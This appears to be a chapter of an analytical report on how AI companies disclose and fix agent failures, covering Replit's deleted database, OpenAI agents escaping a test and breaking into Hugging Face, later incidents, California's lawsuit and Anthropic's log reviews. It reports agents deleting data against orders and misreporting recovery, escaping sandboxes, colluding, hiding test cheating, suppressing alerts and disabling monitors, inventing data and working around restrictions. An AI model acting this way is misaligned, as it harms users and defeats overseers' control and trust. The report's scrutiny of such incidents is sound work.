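In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it himself. He was posting about the project on X every day, so Replit could not have hidden the failure.

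Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Within days, he announced that Replit was separating development databases from live ones. He also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

These are good responses by the standard described earlier. A planning mode enforces a freeze with software, whereas Lemkin had only an instruction that the agent could ignore. But none of the changes made the agent more likely to follow instructions or to report the damage accurately.

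The failure did no obvious harm to Replit's business. The company raised $250 million that September at a valuation of $3 billion. Its fix protected only its own customers, and nine months later a different company's agent deleted PocketOS's live data.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

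Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but did not identify who was responsible. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

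According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and told OpenAI that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced that it was responsible the next day.

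OpenAI disclosed the break-in one day after discovering it, which is fast but weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face already had a clue that led to OpenAI, so staying silent would probably not have worked for long. The delay came from OpenAI not noticing the break-in until a week after it ended.

OpenAI then released the rest of the story in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its agents were responsible |
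| 28 July | They had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August (conference talk) | They had been cooperating for months without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 26 August (technical report) | Staff had seen warning signs in late May, and after an alert on 27 June had let the tests continue |

The facts about OpenAI's own mistakes came out last, after the facts about the agents. OpenAI's first statement (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI itself had caught the break-in. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

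Some of the delay has an innocent explanation. Forlini reports that OpenAI had searched more than 7 billion log entries by early August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although an internal team had observed some of it in May. But staff investigated the 27 June alert at the time, so OpenAI probably had a record of the decision to let the tests continue. The public learned about it 36 days after the first statement.

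That decision should affect how much people trust OpenAI. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face two weeks later, so stopping the tests might have prevented the attack. Someone who read only the July statement would have blamed unusually capable models and a flaw in outside software. The August report gave them reason to also doubt how well OpenAI responds to its own alarms.

### Critics and outside investigators

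Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI took responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. His praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, when the two companies were still working out what had happened. Four days later, he was calling for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences.

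*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also asked for far more information about this case and about how AI companies use their own models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research listed 13 points to explore, including whether the two models involved had colluded.

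Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, which Fortune (2026) covered alongside a seven-point update from OpenAI. OpenAI's 37-page report followed four weeks later, on the same day as a 91-page study by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked for the outside study and supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent.

The outside study improved the public account of why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI had said that they did it to get solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. This is worse news for anyone who relies on an agent's reports of its own work, because the agents were trying to hide their cheating.

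The study did not cover how well OpenAI had responded. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the failure applies to ordinary work. The break-in would be less alarming if the agents had been told to win by any means than if they had been told to stay within the test.

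Forlini also criticised the technical report for leaving out code and examples of the agents' messages. OpenAI did quote many of the messages in its blog post that day, including some in which agents refused to take part.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's largest planned training runs remained on hold and that new safeguards would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The safeguards could cost much more than the investigation, whose likely cost was estimated at $7 million. If the affected training cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the safeguards would add $200 million a year.

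OpenAI had another reason for the pause besides the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. That policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. It is therefore unclear how much of the pause OpenAI would have carried out without the break-in.

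The new safeguards include more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, at least for its review of past runs, so catching the same behaviour again is not an independent test of them. Staff had also received an alert on 27 June and decided not to act on it.

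A new rule about alerts addresses that problem more directly. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to real activity by the agents, so they would have had to pause the tests under this rule if the alert counted as severe.

OpenAI also found that, in tests like the one that led to the break-in, models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Customers therefore have good reason to lose less trust in ChatGPT than if its agents had escaped with all these safeguards switched on. But OpenAI's summary gives only the ratio, not the rates. A fall from 10% of runs to 0.1%, for example, would still leave one failure in every thousand runs.

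The August changes did not fully contain the models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run of this kind.

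OpenAI then moved this work offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, has sections on how those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These tests are better evidence than a promise, because they could fail and sometimes did. By November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stopped work if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. Staff could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

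### The incidents nobody had reported

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they weren't allowed to use and uploaded files to public websites. One invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures.

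These disclosures are better evidence of candour than the one in July, because outsiders do not seem to have discovered the incidents. They also matter more to the many customers who ask agents to look up financial figures, since few customers ask agents to take hacking tests.

OpenAI has set itself a deadline of six business days to disclose future incidents that are straightforward, and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, follow a slower process. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, so the deadlines are firmest for the incidents likely to do the least damage to trust. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders have the most to lose if the news is bad.

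A much larger number appeared ten days later in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), which relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had together recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents.

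That figure shows that the few incidents OpenAI had described in detail were a tiny, hand-picked sample. Customers could not tell whether OpenAI had picked the worst, the most instructive or the easiest to explain. Without the number of runs, the figure can't show whether a recall would be justified, and the companies may have counted blocked attempts to open forbidden websites as well as successful intrusions.

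### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the break-in and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. A separate coalition of 15 states had also demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Pennsylvania announcement described the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI says it never intended to release the model and has since locked it away.

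As part of its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

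OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company also objected to being singled out for a problem at "every major AI lab". Both sides could be right about the disclosures, since OpenAI could have published a lot about one incident and very little about 80 others. The court had not ruled by early December.

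The penalties could be trivial or severe, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost OpenAI $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

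The suit could make companies either more or less open. Punishing OpenAI for withholding details from investigators would discourage concealment. But Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If voluntary reports like that one mainly help people sue, other companies have a reason to stop publishing them or to look less hard for problems. California's existing reporting law doesn't remove the incentive to look less hard, because its deadlines start when a company discovers an incident.

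### Anthropic searches its own logs

The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to review its records that month for failures of its own, and it found the three intrusions described earlier. Its customers learned something about Claude because a competitor's agents had failed.

In a wider review, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet and acted on real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic notified everyone affected.

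Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. That rate may make the models look safer than they are, because most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to reach a real system by accident. If only 4,000 gave a model that chance, the rate among them was one in a thousand. The scan could also have missed cases.

Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent tests run with its own containment tools and found no model that had broken through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. Models did exploit several setup mistakes, but they didn't compromise any outside systems.

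On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A faulty setup doesn't fully explain these cases, though it is a fair explanation for a model that thought it was in a simulation. Users also restrict what agents may do, so they are likely to see agents work around restrictions too. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

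In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it did little harm, and the police might never have known that an AI had sent it. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

As with OpenAI, the delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the problem and any time it took to decide what to say. The problem would probably have stayed secret if Anthropic had not disclosed it, so this is one of the clearer examples of voluntary disclosure. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be open, because it was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that hides important problems before a sale.

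### A model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards for alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users want. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

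In this case, OpenAI dropped a product before customers could see it fail, in the same autumn that its revenue stalled. A company that cared only about hiding failures could have risked releasing the model. But the events of July had also made another public failure more damaging, so the decision fits the view that the threat of losing trust makes companies more careful.

One cancelled release can't show that OpenAI's standards had become stricter. Outsiders would need to know how earlier models scored on the same tests, and whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had failed them before July. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and did well in Gray Swan's tests, but customers can't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra because those tests cover only publicly available models.

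### How far the cases support either view

All the companies changed something after their failures, and some of the changes limited their own work. OpenAI slowed its research, and Anthropic restricted its own tests after finding failures that outsiders had mostly missed. This suggests that companies do more than hide problems when they risk losing trust. But customers' trust may not have been the reason for these changes, since both companies also faced lawsuits, new laws and employees who were worried about safety.

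The evidence of secrecy is strongest at Cruise, which admitted to filing a false report. At OpenAI, the evidence is a state's unproven allegations and a first statement that left out earlier warnings. Cruise also suffered the worst consequences, but that doesn't show that secrecy usually fails, because a company that successfully hid a failure would not be on the list.

This selection can make companies look much more open than they are. Suppose they have 100 serious failures, disclose 40 and hide 60, and outsiders discover 12 of the hidden ones. The public then knows of 52 failures, 77% of which the companies disclosed themselves, even though they hid 60% of the total. The cases here could come from an industry like this or from a fairly honest one.

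The fixes are also hard to judge from company announcements. Replit's customers can check whether their live database is separate, and OpenAI did test its own barriers by attacking them. But the companies' accounts don't include comparable failure rates for their agents from before and after the changes. OpenAI's August safeguards looked thorough when announced, but a model got onto the internet the following month.
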